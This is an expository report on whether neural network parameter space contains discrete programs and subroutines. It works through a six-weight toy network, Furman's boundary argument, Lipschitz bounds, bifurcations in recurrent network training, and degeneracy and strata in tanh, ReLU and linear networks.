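# Modularity and Discrete Subroutines in Neural Network Parameter Space

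## How a continuous network could contain a discrete program

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. Training makes small corrections to the weights until the network's outputs match a set of examples. A computer program, by contrast, consists of separate instructions and subroutines, and a programmer can add or delete a whole one at a time. Yet researchers who take trained networks apart sometimes find mechanisms that resemble programs. For example, one small network trained to add numbers on a clock face got its answers by trigonometry. Researchers who study modularity in parameter space investigate whether and how a continuous space of possible weights can contain discrete programs with discrete parts.

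### A network with six weights

For example, a network could receive two non-negative numbers, x₁ and x₂, and have two hidden units that compute intermediate values, h₁ and h₂. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs and replaces it with zero if it is negative. The first unit has weights 1 and 0, so h₁ = max(0, x₁), and the second has weights −1 and 1, so h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁). The output is y = u·h₁ + v·h₂, where u and v are two more weights.

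When u and v are both 1, the inputs 3 and 5 give h₁ = 3, h₂ = 2 and y = 5. The inputs 5 and 3 give h₁ = 5, h₂ = 0 and y = 5. The network returns the larger of its two inputs. Calculating the output from the inputs in this way is called a forward pass.

Suppose training has so far brought v only to 0.5. On the inputs 3 and 5, the output is 4, but the right answer is 5. The loss measures the error, commonly as the squared difference, which here is 1. Gradient descent computes the slope of the loss with respect to each weight and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. For v, the slope is 2 × (4 − 5) × 2 = −4, so with a step size of 0.05, v rises by 0.2 to 0.7. With the other weights unchanged, the output becomes 4.4 and the loss falls to 0.36. Developers train large language models with refinements of this procedure, adjusting billions of weights instead of six.

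The six weights are the coordinates of a point in a six-dimensional space. A network's parameter space contains all possible settings of its weights and biases (biases are constants that many networks add at each unit). The parameter-function map takes each point in that space to the input-output function the network computes with those settings. Gradient descent depends on this map being smooth, or at least smooth in pieces, so that a small change in the weights produces a small change in the output and there is a slope to follow.

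Different parameter settings can give the same function. In the small network, doubling both weights into the second hidden unit and halving v leaves every output unchanged, and so does swapping the two hidden units. The number of settings that give the same function depends on the architecture. Shahverdi, Marchetti and Kohn (2026), in *Learning on a Razor's Edge*, studied fully connected networks whose units apply a sufficiently generic polynomial instead of the cut-off at zero. They proved that almost every function such a network can compute comes from only finitely many parameter settings. That result is about functions on all possible inputs, and it is much easier for settings to agree on a finite list of inputs. When a network has more weights than the list has entries, the settings that agree on the list usually form continuous families.

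### The same answers by different methods

A table can store the hundred sums from 0 + 0 to 9 + 9. A counting rule can produce the same sums by starting at the first number and adding one as many times as the second number specifies. The table and the rule compute the same function on these hundred pairs, but in different ways. Their outputs differ for 12 + 7, which the rule can compute but the table doesn't include. For addition on a clock face, a table can include every possible input, so it can match the rule on all of them.

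Computer scientists have long distinguished a function from the method used to compute it. *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* (Yanofsky, 2006) places algorithms between programs and functions. Many programs can express the same algorithm, and several algorithms can compute the same function, as quicksort and mergesort both sort a list. Yanofsky uses "program" to mean the written text. In a neural network, the nearest thing to written text is the list of weights, but "program" usually refers to the level above it, the method by which the network gets from input to output. From here on, this report uses "program" in that second sense, except when discussing computer scientists' own usage.

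Zach Furman's LessWrong essay *Deep learning as program synthesis* (2026) gives a rough definition of this layer, in which a program is a solution composed of simple pieces that each take only a few inputs. For example, a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, reads one cell of its tape at a time, and a logic gate takes two or three bits. Without a limit on inputs, a single piece could be a lookup table for the whole problem, and composition would be unnecessary. Furman first wrote that composing small pieces yields Boolean circuits, which are as powerful as any other model of computation. After a reader pointed out that a single circuit handles inputs of only one length, Furman agreed that the claim holds for uniform families of circuits, in which one procedure generates a circuit for every length.

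The parts of a composition must be discrete, though the values that pass between them can be continuous, as in an analogue computer. A description of the composition lists its parts and states which part feeds which, and each part is either on the list or not. In the small network, h₂ can take the value 2 or 0.37, but the comparison step in "compare the inputs, then add the difference" is either included in the description or left out.

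This definition is hard to apply to networks. A hidden unit takes in few inputs only if most of its incoming weights are zero. Ordinary training seldom makes a weight exactly zero, so someone has to judge which small weights count as absent. Because the weights vary continuously, they don't by themselves determine a list of separate pieces.

Artemy Kolchinsky objected in the comments on the essay that there was no gap between continuous networks and discrete programs. He argued that a network with its weights is already a program, and that the weights are discrete too because computers store them with finite precision. He suggested that people who say networks find short programs really mean that networks find simple functions. Furman replied by describing three layers: the parameters, then an "effective program", then the function. He compared this to a field-programmable gate array, a chip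 made of generic logic blocks that an engineer configures into a particular circuit. Every configuration file for the chip has the same length, but the circuits range from trivial to intricate because a configuration can leave blocks dead or redundant.

Furman keeps the middle layer because training acts on the implementation. Two settings with identical functions have identical losses, but their gradients can differ, so their functions can differ after the next step. In the small network, v = 0.5 with the second unit's weights at −1 and 1 gives the same function as v = 0.25 with those weights doubled. On the inputs 3 and 5, a gradient step on v alone, with the same learning rate, takes the output from 4 to 4.4 in the original and from 4 to 5.6 in the rescaled copy.

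The same example limits what the reply can establish. Few people would call the rescaled network a different program, since it makes the same comparison and the same addition. Different behaviour under training shows that the function leaves something out, but what is missing may be only the network's position in parameter space, not a program. Furman grants that it is not obvious how to make "effective program" precise.

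### Furman's walk between two programs

The most direct way to make this idea precise would be to divide parameter space into regions, one for each program, so that every setting in a region implements that region's program. Furman argues that this approach fails.

Furman's argument supposes that A contains a subroutine, a part doing one identifiable job, which B lacks. A continuous path runs from a point that clearly implements A to one that clearly implements B. The parameter-function map is smooth, so the network's behaviour changes continuously along the path. The subroutine has to disappear somewhere on the way, but no point differs noticeably from its neighbours, so Furman concludes that there is "no canonical place to draw a line". A sharp boundary would seem to need a jump in behaviour, which smoothness seems to rule out.

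The small network implements program A, "return the larger input", at v = 1 and program B, "return the first input", at v = 0. A has a subroutine that B lacks, which checks whether the second input is larger and, if so, adds the difference to the first. As v decreases from 1 to 0 with every other weight fixed, the output for the inputs 3 and 5 falls continuously from 5 to 3. At v = 0.5 the network returns the midpoint between the first input and the larger one, which for these inputs is 4, and neither program returns that.

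One could put the boundary at exactly v = 0, where the second unit stops contributing. Region B would then be a thin slice of the space, and a network with v = 0.000001 would count as running the comparison even though no practical test could detect it. One could instead put the boundary at v = 0.5, or wherever the error passes some tolerance, but then its position would depend on the tolerance.

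Furman calls the problem with the simple partition "fatal". In his view, the idea that networks learn programs will be a coherent scientific claim only once mathematicians have worked out what a space of programs is geometrically, which nobody has done yet. He thinks the most promising clue is degeneracy, meaning that at some parameter settings, such as those with dead units, a network acts like a smaller one.

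Part of the difficulty is older than neural networks and does not come from smoothness. In *When are two algorithms the same?*, Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argued that no precise equivalence relation on written programs captures what people mean by "the same algorithm". One of their examples is a decision tree with 63 yes-or-no questions. A stepwise search asks the top question, follows the answer down, and reaches a result after six questions. A table look-up asks all 63 questions at the start and finds the result in one enormous table. A chain of algorithms connects the two. Each asks the first k questions at once, uses a table for those, and continues step by step, so k = 1 gives the stepwise search and k = 63 gives the table look-up. Neighbouring algorithms differ by what looks like bookkeeping, so a reasonable person could call every neighbouring pair the same and the two ends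 different.

Blass and colleagues build a similar chain from mergesort to insertion sort by varying the size of the small stacks sorted by hand before merging. Every program in these chains is discrete, so making the weights discrete, as Kolchinsky's objection suggests, would not by itself supply the missing boundary. Blass and colleagues also argue that whether two programs should count as the same algorithm depends on the purpose of the comparison. Someone short of memory may consider them different when someone writing a proof would not.

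A division of parameter space into countries could also fail because the countries overlap. Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, compares two versions of Euclid's method for finding a greatest common divisor. One takes remainders, and the other finds each remainder by repeated subtraction. Any written program that implements the subtraction version also implements the remainder version, but not the reverse, because a program can find remainders by other means. On this account, a single written program implements many nested algorithms at different levels of detail. If the same is true of networks, a point in parameter space would have several labels, and it would be a mistake to look for a map with one label per point.

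Much of the space might also carry no informative label. Seiller concedes that the full list of a network's matrices is formally an algorithm, but he wants an algorithm to be much shorter than the program it describes. A counting argument shows that the share of programs of a given size with such a short description tends to zero as the size grows, and he infers that we should not expect generic parameter settings to have one. But trained networks are far from generic, and the argument does not establish whether training leads to the rare settings that do have short descriptions.

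A graded measure may suit these cases better than a sharp boundary. *When are two algorithms the same?* (2025), which shares its title with an earlier paper by Blass and colleagues, replaces the yes-or-no relation with a distance between programs that compute the same function. The distance is defined using chains of transformations that preserve the function. It could show that neighbours in a chain are close even when the ends are far apart. However, it covers only programs that compute the same function, and the function changes along Furman's path.

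### Regions, parts and times

The claim that a network contains a program with discrete subroutines combines three separate questions, and evidence on one may not help answer the others.

Furman's path is relevant to whether parameter space divides into program regions. The question covers all possible parameter settings, including those no training run will ever reach. Answering it would require a rule that assigns a program to each point and a reason to prefer that rule to the alternatives.

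In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) tested whether the parameters of a single network split into parts, using image and language models. In one task, a network had to pick the odd one out of four pictures, where the rule was that one shape lies inside another and touches it. This rule combines two subroutines, "inside" and "contact". The researchers searched for a mask, a list of zeros and ones that keeps some weights and deletes the rest, such that the remaining subnetwork could judge "inside". They then inverted the mask, deleting that subnetwork and keeping everything else. If the network has separate parts, the subnetwork should do well on "inside" and badly on "contact", and the rest of the network should do the reverse. A network that had stored a template for the combined rule should show no such difference. Many of the models contained separable subnetworks, though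 most did not divide the task perfectly.

A network can split cleanly into parts even if no boundary in parameter space marks where those parts first appear. At v = 0.5, deleting the small network's second hidden unit leaves a network that returns the first input. This identifies the part that does the comparing, but it doesn't help determine the value of v at which a comparison began.

The time at which training adds a part depends on the path training takes through parameter space and how long it spends along each stretch. Suppose v stays near 0 for ten thousand steps and then climbs to 1 within fifty. We can date the comparison's arrival to those fifty steps without deciding which value of v marks the boundary. If v instead rises gradually over the whole run, even an agreed boundary at 0.5 gives a date that means little, because the network was almost the same a thousand steps earlier.

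Furman suspects that regions and times are connected. Programs that share structure might lie near one another in parameter space, with simpler programs on the way to more complex ones. Gradient descent could then build a program up piece by piece instead of searching through all programs at random. He calls the idea speculative and imprecise, and testing it would require a definition of when two programs are adjacent.

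## What smoothness rules out and what it leaves open

Furman's argument infers blurred boundaries from smooth behaviour. That inference fails as it stands, but a weaker version of it has a short proof.

### Every useful label jumps somewhere

A program label is any rule that assigns each point in parameter space one program from a list. Suppose the label is A at the start of a path and something else at the end, and let t run from 0 to 1 along the path. Let t* be the largest value of t for which the label is A at every earlier point. Then every stretch of the path around t*, however short, contains both a point labelled A and a point labelled something else, so the label jumps at t*.

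A label that assigns a program to each point in parameter space is continuous if every point has a neighbourhood in which the label stays the same. A continuous label therefore can't change along any path. Because parameter space is connected, a path joins any two of its points, so a continuous label must give the same program everywhere. Any label that distinguishes even two programs has a boundary, which smoothness can't prevent. The important question is whether the network's behaviour must also jump at that boundary.

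School algebra shows that it doesn't. The polynomial x² + bx + c has two real roots when b² is greater than 4c, one when they are equal, and none when b² is smaller. With b = 2 and c = 0.99, the roots are −1.1 and −0.9. At c = 1 they meet at −1. At c = 1.01 the whole curve has risen by only 0.02, but its lowest point is now 0.01 above the axis, so there are no real roots. The number of real roots labels each point (b, c) in the plane, and the label changes exactly at b² = 4c, so nobody has to choose a tolerance.

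That boundary seems natural because everyone agrees on what a root is. The definition of a subroutine in a neural network is less settled, so the example shows only that an exact boundary can coexist with smooth behaviour.

### How far the outputs can move

A Lipschitz bound makes "smooth" quantitative. It gives a constant C such that moving the parameters a distance d changes the output by at most C times d. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024), in *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations*, start from a known bound for fully connected networks built from ReLUs, units that replace negative values with zero. If no weight changes by more than d, the output on an input x changes by at most

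(W·|x| + 1) · W · L² · R^(L−1) · d

Here L is the number of layers, W is the width of the widest layer, |x| is the largest entry of the input, and R limits the size of each layer's weight matrix.

The six-weight network that returns the larger of two numbers has L = 2, W = 2 and R = 2. If its output weight v moves from 1 to 0.99, the output for the inputs 3 and 5 changes by 0.02, well below the formula's upper bound of 1.76.

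The bound is loose partly because it measures distance weight by weight, which puts two rescaled copies of the same network far apart. Gonon and colleagues instead multiply the weights along each route from an input to the output and compare those products, which don't change when a unit is rescaled. In the example, two routes pass through v and each product changes by 0.01, so the new bound is 5 × 0.02 = 0.1. This version holds only if no weight changes sign between the two networks, and it doesn't cover attention, the operation language models use to combine information from different positions in a text.

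If two networks' outputs differ by δ on an input, their parameters must lie at least δ/C apart. This minimum distance can be very small in a deep network because the factor R^(L−1) grows exponentially with depth. With R = 2 and fifty layers, it exceeds 500 trillion. The bound therefore allows a deep network's behaviour to change almost completely over a tiny distance in parameter space.

### Fading a subroutine in

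If we rename v as t, the path between the two small programs is f = f_B + t·g, where f_B is the first input and g = max(0, x₂ − x₁) is what the comparison subroutine adds. The subroutine is absent only at t = 0, though its effect is negligible when t is just above zero.

Suppose we now turn the output into a decision, answering "yes" if it is above 4 and "no" otherwise. For the inputs 3 and 5, the output is 3 + 2t, so the answer flips at t = 0.5. For 1 and 5, the output is 1 + 4t, so the answer flips at t = 0.75. For 3.9 and 5, it flips at about t = 0.09. Each flip is sharp, but its location depends on the inputs, and every t between 0 and 1 is the flip point for some pair. The flips therefore don't identify a single t at which the subroutine appears.

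Replacing the factor t with a steep gate, sigmoid(β(t − ½)), brings the flips closer together. The sigmoid is a smooth S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, and β sets its steepness. It reaches 10% and 90% at inputs of −2.197 and 2.197, so the gate goes from 10% to 90% open over a width of 4.39/β. At β = 100 the width is 0.044, and the three flips that were spread between 0.09 and 0.75 fall between 0.477 and 0.511. The choice of tolerance then has little effect on where along the path the subroutine is judged to arrive.

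The gated function is smooth for every finite β, and its slope with respect to t is never more than β/4 times g. A transition can therefore be narrow enough for any practical purpose without being discontinuous. The gate also removes the plain path's one exact boundary, because a sigmoid never reaches zero. Even at t = 0, g is still present with a weight of about 2 × 10⁻²².

### Rules that produce exact boundaries

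Turning outputs into decisions is the most familiar way to get exact boundaries in parameter space. In *The Real Tropical Geometry of Neural Networks*, Brandenburg, Loho and Montúfar (2024) study ReLU classifiers that answer according to the sign of their output. They divide the parameter space by how the classifier sorts a fixed dataset into two classes, and show that the parameters that produce a given number of errors need not form one connected region. This division depends only on the classifier's answers, so it doesn't distinguish between two different programs that give the same answers on the dataset.

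If a network must be correct on inputs of every length, the region for a given function can shrink to nothing. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, considered PARITY, the task of deciding whether a string of bits has an even or odd number of ones. Flipping any single bit changes the right answer. They proved that if a sufficiently wide transformer (the architecture behind most language models) computes such a function, even tiny random changes to its weights substantially change its predictions on long enough strings.

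Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, measured how much of parameter space such functions occupy. They count an output as "yes" only if it is at least some margin ξ, and as "no" only if it is at most −ξ. Outputs in between count as neither, so for any given input, a strip of undecided networks separates those that output "yes" from those that output "no".

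Their results depend on a small constant in layer normalisation, the step in which a transformer divides its intermediate values by their spread. If the constant is positive, one Lipschitz bound holds for the whole transformer, and no setting of the weights computes any non-constant function of bit strings correctly at every length. If it is zero, some settings can compute PARITY, but they have zero volume, so a random starting point will almost surely miss them. The same holds for FIRST, which returns the first bit. Hahn and Rofin note that transformers learn FIRST well in practice. This is compatible with the zero-volume result because a network can be right at the lengths people test and still fail at much greater ones. Kövér and colleagues conjecture that the settings that compute MAJORITY, which tests whether ones outnumber zeros, do have positive volume.

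A recurrent network, which feeds its state back into itself at every step, can more than meet the same requirement. *Exact Solutions and Topological Phase Transitions to Boolean Logic in Minimal RNNs* (Anselmi, 2026) trained such networks to add binary numbers one digit at a time. The smallest kept only two numbers in its state, which had to encode both the current digit of the sum and the carry. The training sets held 256, 64 or 16 sums, and the loss fell abruptly to zero.

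Anselmi proved that some of the resulting networks add numbers of any length correctly. Their states stay within separate zones, and each step maps the zones into their own interiors, so a slight change to the weights still leaves the states inside. Exact adders therefore fill small open regions of parameter space instead of isolated points. This comes close to what Furman wanted, since every network in such a region handles the carry by the same discrete rules. But the result doesn't assign a program to networks outside the regions it identifies.

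ReLU units create exact boundaries in parameter space even without any decision at the output. *Constraining the outputs of ReLU neural networks* (Alexandr and Montúfar, 2025) divides the whole parameter space into non-overlapping cells according to which hidden units are on for each input in a fixed dataset. Within a cell, the units that are on for an input act as plain sums and the rest contribute nothing. The outputs are therefore multilinear in the parameters, meaning that they change linearly when one weight varies and the others stay fixed.

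In the six-weight network, the second hidden unit computes max(0, w·x₁ + x₂), with w = −1. For the inputs x₁ = 5 and x₂ = 3, the unit is off, and it switches on when w rises above −0.6. For 3 and 5, it is on, and it switches off when w falls to −5/3. The output is continuous at both boundaries, since a unit that has just switched on contributes almost nothing. Adding the pair 4 and 5 to the dataset creates another boundary at w = −1.25, although the network hasn't changed.

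These cells also fail to separate networks that have the subroutine on Furman's path from those that lack it. The output weight v does not affect whether a hidden unit is on, so the networks with v = 1 and v = 0 lie in the same cell, although they run different programs. Activation patterns give exact boundaries, but there is no general reason to expect these boundaries to match those between programs.

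*Canonical activation patterns and ReLU pattern varieties* (2026) removes the dependence on a dataset. For ReLU networks without biases, the label is the set of all on-off patterns that occur across the input space, excluding those that occur only on borders between regions. In a network with two hidden units and two inputs, which may now be negative, each unit switches along a line through the origin. Two different lines create all four combinations of on and off, but only two combinations remain if the lines coincide. As one unit's weights rotate, the label therefore changes only when its line coincides with the other unit's, and it changes back immediately afterwards. Almost all of parameter space has one label, and the exceptions form thin sets.

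Equality conditions on the weights, such as v = 0 or the ones that define those thin sets, create exact boundaries and can make units redundant. The other source of exact boundaries is a limit, such as infinitely many training examples or computation steps.

### A memory that begins at w = 1

The simplest recurrent network has one number, x, as its state and one weight, w. At every step it replaces x with tanh(w·x), where tanh is a smooth function that maps any number to one between −1 and 1. The network can store one bit if positive starting values lead to one lasting state and negative starting values lead to another.

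For w between 0 and 1, every starting value shrinks towards zero and is eventually lost. Above 1 there are two stable states, one positive and one negative (about 0.50 and −0.50 at w = 1.1). A qualitative change like this in a system's long-run behaviour is called a bifurcation. This one, at exactly w = 1, is a pitchfork bifurcation, in which one stable state splits into two opposite ones.

But after any finite number of steps, the state is a smooth function of w, because it is tanh applied that many times. Starting from x = 1, the state evolves as follows.

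| w | After 10 steps | After 100 steps | After 10,000 steps | In the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 1.01 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

After ten steps the three networks are hard to tell apart. Corral (2024), in *Universal finite-time scaling*, derived a general formula for how such differences sharpen. For this network, it gives a state of approximately √(3G(2y)/(2ℓ)) after ℓ steps, where y = ℓ(w − 1) and G(z) = z/(1 − e^(−z)), with G(0) = 1. G is smooth, and the sharp corner at w = 1 appears only as ℓ goes to infinity. Because w enters through the product ℓ(w − 1), the width of the blurred zone around w = 1 is proportional to 1/ℓ.

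Close to the bifurcation, a network without permanent memory can also retain information for a long time. *Finite-time scaling on low-dimensional map bifurcations* (2025) gives the settling time near such a point as scaling with 1/|m − 1|, where m is the slope of the update at the resting state. Here m = w, so at w = 0.99 the trace of the starting value fades over about 100 steps. The network therefore has usable memory for a 20-step task, even though w is below the bifurcation at w = 1.

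Even the threshold at w = 1 depends on how an observer reads the bit. The update never changes the sign of x when w is positive, so in exact arithmetic an observer who looks only at the sign could recover the bit after any number of steps, including at w = 0.5. An observer who requires the state to stay at least 0.1 away from zero would find that memory becomes permanent at about w = 1.003.

### Bifurcations during training

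Kenji Doya pointed out in 1992 that a recurrent network can cross bifurcations during training, and that the loss may then jump. Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues proved such a link for ReLU-based recurrent networks in *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training* (2023). In one type of bifurcation, a stable state moves off to infinity, and the slope of the loss becomes infinite. In another, a stable state collides with a border where a unit switches on or off, and the slope drops to zero.

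Bifurcations divide a recurrent network's parameter space into regions according to which stable states or repeating cycles exist. The regions for different cycles can overlap. Eisenmann and colleagues show a two-unit network in which a cycle of length two and a cycle of length three are stable at the same weights, so a label for those weights would have to list both. The starting state determines which cycle the network follows.

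They also tracked bifurcations during training. In a toy problem with two adjustable weights, the loss jumped as soon as the training path crossed a bifurcation curve. They then trained a 272-parameter network to reproduce the electrical activity of a rodent neuron. The network was already doing this fairly well when it crossed a bifurcation. Its state then diverged towards minus infinity, and it lost what it had learned. Mixing states inferred from the data into the network's own states during training can avoid that type of bifurcation.

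In other systems, crossing a bifurcation adds an ability. *Memorisation and forgetting in a learning Hopfield neural network* (2025) follows an 81-unit network of a type that stores memories as stable states. At time 6.5 in its training, a pitchfork bifurcation created two such states. Two more appeared at about 22.9, and another four at 35.9. Training adds a memory of this kind at an exact time, even though the weights change continuously.

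An abrupt fall in the loss is poor evidence that a bifurcation has occurred. *Ghost mechanism* (Dinc, Cirakman and colleagues, 2025) analyses a model with one state κ and one learnable number r, in which κ changes at the rate r + κ². The model must keep its output off for a time T and then switch it on. The bifurcation is at r = 0. When r is slightly positive, the state stays near zero for a time π/(2√r) before it escapes, so the model can produce any delay it needs by making r small. The best value of r is π²/(4T²), which is about 0.00025 for T = 100.

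Training started at ten times that value, and the loss stayed nearly flat before falling abruptly around step 1,500. Because r stayed positive throughout this run, the model learned its task suddenly without crossing the boundary. With a larger learning rate, r overshot into a region where the output never switched on and the gradient was zero, so learning stopped. Dinc and colleagues found the same pattern in a 100-unit recurrent network, which solved the task at a low learning rate but, at a higher one, crossed a bifurcation and could not recover.

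Crossing a bifurcation can also help one part of a task and harm another. Hazelden and Shea-Brown (2026), in *Center-Manifold Reduction of Learning at Bifurcations*, trained a network to settle at one of two fixed points from some starting states and to circle in a stable orbit from others. The network acquired the fixed points abruptly near step 8,800, as bifurcations occurred, and its error on the orbit rose at the same time. Hazelden and Shea-Brown argue that near a bifurcation the network's states become extremely sensitive to one combination of weights, so gradient descent mostly changes that combination, whether or not the change helps the other subtask.

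The sensitivity is still finite in any finite run. For a bifurcation like the one at w = 1, they show that the sensitivity grows at most in proportion to the number of steps. They also warn against treating every jump in the loss as an isolated bifurcation. *Understanding and controlling the geometry of memory organization in RNNs* (2025) raises a related doubt about whether researchers concentrate on bifurcations because networks gain abilities only that way or because bifurcations are convenient to analyse.

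### The claim that survives

Furman's stronger statement, that a sharp boundary would imply a discontinuity in behaviour, is false. The roots of the quadratic and the activation cells of a ReLU network are both counterexamples.

It is true, more narrowly, that no label can distinguish programs by their behaviour alone and also ignore all sufficiently small differences in behaviour. Suppose a label depends only on the function a network computes, and functions close enough to a given one receive the same label. Small changes to the weights make small changes to the function, so every point in parameter space has a neighbourhood on which the label stays the same. The label is therefore continuous, and by the argument about paths it must be constant.

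Each exact boundary violates one of those conditions. A threshold on the output violates tolerance, because an arbitrarily small change can flip an answer. Activation patterns and equality conditions depend on the weights as well as the function. A limit replaces the function with long-run behaviour, which need not vary continuously with the weights.

Furman's phrase "no canonical place" therefore still holds as a claim that smoothness doesn't settle where one program ends and another begins. The outputs along a path don't by themselves determine which of these rules to use, so anyone who proposes a boundary between programs needs a further reason for it. The v = 0 example suggests one test, which is that a good rule should at least detect when the comparison disappears.

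## Parameters at which a network acts like a smaller one

Furman proposes that programs correspond to strata instead of regions on a map. A stratum is a set of parameters that share the same kind of degeneracy, and it often has fewer dimensions than the space around it, as a line does in a plane. In the six-weight network, the settings with v = 0 form a five-dimensional slice of the six-dimensional parameter space, and on that slice the network acts like one with a single hidden unit. The thinness that made this slice seem unsuitable as a region for program B is expected if programs correspond to strata, because the weights have to satisfy an equation, such as v = 0, for a part to be missing.

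*Deep learning as program synthesis* only sketches the proposal that movement through parameter space could add or remove a subroutine by changing the network's "effective size".

### Directions that change nothing

A parameter setting w is degenerate if some non-zero direction d satisfies

d₁·∂f/∂w₁ + d₂·∂f/∂w₂ + … = 0 for every input x.

A small step in that direction leaves the network's function unchanged to first order, meaning that any effect shrinks faster than the step itself.

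The six-weight network has two such directions when u and v are both 1, one for rescaling each hidden unit. Because ReLU units always allow rescaling, the network counts as degenerate everywhere, and only the number of directions is informative. At v = 0 there are three directions, because the second unit's two incoming weights no longer affect the output and the first unit can still be rescaled.

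*Functional Dimension of Feedforward ReLU Neural Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues, 2022) defines functional dimension as the number of independent ways in which tiny changes to the parameters can change the function. Along Furman's path it is 4 whenever v is above zero and 3 at v = 0, so it identifies the exact point at which the comparison disappears, which activation patterns did not.

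### Redundant tanh units

The theory is simpler for networks with one hidden layer of tanh units, which don't have the rescaling symmetry. With one input, such a network computes

f(x) = d + a₁·tanh(b₁x + c₁) + … + aₕ·tanh(bₕx + cₕ).

Héctor Sussmann proved in 1992 that a smaller network can compute the same function exactly when at least one of these conditions holds:

- A unit's outgoing weight a is zero, so it contributes nothing.
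- A unit's incoming weight b is zero, so it contributes a constant, which the output bias d can absorb.
- Two units have the same b and c. One unit can replace them if its outgoing weight is the sum of theirs.
- Two units have opposite b and c. Since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), one unit can replace them if its outgoing weight is the difference of theirs.

*Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2023) defines the rank of a parameter setting as the smallest number of hidden units that can compute the same function. An efficient algorithm finds the rank by removing constant units, merging units whose incoming weights and biases are equal or opposite, and then removing any merged unit whose outgoing weights cancel. For example, 2·tanh(x + 1) + 3·tanh(x + 1) + 4·tanh(−x − 1) equals tanh(x + 1), so its rank is 1. If the 4 becomes a 5, the three units' outputs cancel and the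 rank is 0, although none of the units has a zero weight.

A setting whose rank equals its number of hidden units is irreducible, and any other setting is reducible. The fibre of a function is the set of all settings that compute it. For an irreducible tanh network, the fibre consists of isolated points, because the only changes that preserve the function are swapping units and flipping the signs of a unit's weights. With three hidden units, there are 3! × 2³ = 48 such points.

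A single redundant unit connects these copies. Suppose a network has a blank unit, with all its weights at zero. We can copy another unit's incoming weight and bias to the blank one without affecting the output, because the blank unit's outgoing weight is zero. The two units now compute the same thing, so we can gradually shift the outgoing weight from the original to the copy. The original then no longer affects the output, so we can set its remaining weights to zero. Two units can trade places by using the blank one as temporary storage.

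*Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (Farrugia-Roberts) uses such moves to prove that a path of straight segments connects any two reducible parameter settings that compute the same function, and that the function stays the same along the path. If half of the hidden units are enough to compute the function, seven segments suffice. This fits the idea of one stratum per program, since a program with spare units no longer splits into dozens of separate copies.

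### Small networks inside larger ones

There are essentially three ways to add one unit to a tanh network without changing its function. The new unit can have zero outgoing weight, have zero incoming weight, or duplicate an existing unit and split that unit's outgoing weight with it. Fukumizu and Amari showed in 2000 that some of the resulting settings are critical points of the larger network's loss, where the slope is zero in every direction.

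The chain rule explains why this happens when a unit is split. Suppose a small network is at a critical point, and we replace a unit with outgoing weight α with two copies whose outgoing weights are sα and (1 − s)α. The slope of the loss with respect to α was zero, and the slope with respect to each new outgoing weight is the same. The slopes for the copies' incoming weights are s and 1 − s times the old ones, which were also zero. Each critical point of the small network therefore becomes a line of critical points in the larger one, with one point for each value of s.

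Adding a unit with zero outgoing weight usually doesn't produce a critical point. If the new unit's output correlates with the network's remaining errors, the loss has a nonzero slope with respect to that weight, and gradient descent will start using the unit. Some critical points do carry over from the smaller network, and training can slow down when it passes close to one.

### Dead ReLU units

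In a tanh network, redundancy requires the parameters to satisfy exact equations, but a ReLU unit can be redundant throughout an open region of parameter space. For example, a unit might compute a·ReLU(bx + c), with b > 0 and inputs x between 0 and 1. The value inside the ReLU is largest at x = 1, where it equals b + c. If b + c ≤ 0, the unit is dead, meaning it outputs zero for every input.

Degenerate settings fill the region on one side of the exact boundary b + c = 0. If we draw b uniformly from 0 to 1 and c from −1 to 1, a quarter of the units start out dead. Inside the region, the loss has zero slope with respect to a, b and c, so gradient descent on the loss can't revive the unit, although in a deeper network changes to earlier layers might. The function is continuous across the boundary, as it is at other activation boundaries.

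A unit can also become irrelevant without being dead. Grigsby and colleagues give the example of a seven-parameter network that computes

ReLU(e·ReLU(ax + b) + f·ReLU(cx + d) + g).

When d is negative and the other six parameters are positive, the graph is flat, then rises, then rises more steeply. Two bend points, two slopes and the starting height determine the graph, so the functional dimension is 5. When c and f are positive and the other five parameters are negative, the graph is zero up to a single bend and then rises at a constant slope, so the functional dimension is only 2. The first hidden unit still switches on for some inputs, but its contribution is negative and the outer ReLU removes it. Both sets of parameters are open because strict inequalities define them.

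Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, found the largest functional dimension for nearly all ReLU architectures. If the input layer and every hidden layer have at least two units, this maximum is the number of parameters minus the number of hidden units. The subtraction accounts for the freedom to rescale each hidden unit. The six-weight network fits the formula, with 6 − 2 = 4. A functional dimension below the maximum indicates redundancy beyond rescaling, so the measure is more useful for finding missing parts.

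### Strata in linear networks

Mathematicians can describe the strata exactly in linear networks, where each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix. In *The Hierarchy of Manifolds in a Stratification*, Shewchuk and Bhattacharya take all the settings of the weights that compute a given linear map and group them by the ranks of the layers' matrices and of the products of consecutive layers' matrices. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent values that can pass through it.

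In the paper's smallest branching example, two inputs feed one hidden unit, which feeds one output, and the network always returns zero. Either the outgoing weight is zero or both incoming weights are, so the solutions form a plane and a line that cross at the origin. On the plane, away from the origin, information reaches the hidden unit but goes no further. On the line, away from the origin, the outgoing weight is nonzero but no information reaches the hidden unit. At the origin, all three weights are zero. These three strata have the same function but different patterns of information flow. Any continuous path from the line to the plane that preserves the function must pass through the origin.

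Shewchuk and Bhattacharya prove that if one stratum touches the edge of another, it lies entirely within that edge. An arbitrarily small change to the weights can open a channel by raising a rank, but it can't lower a rank or close a channel. In a network with 54 weights that computes a map of rank 1, they find 17 strata, with dimensions from 11 to 35.

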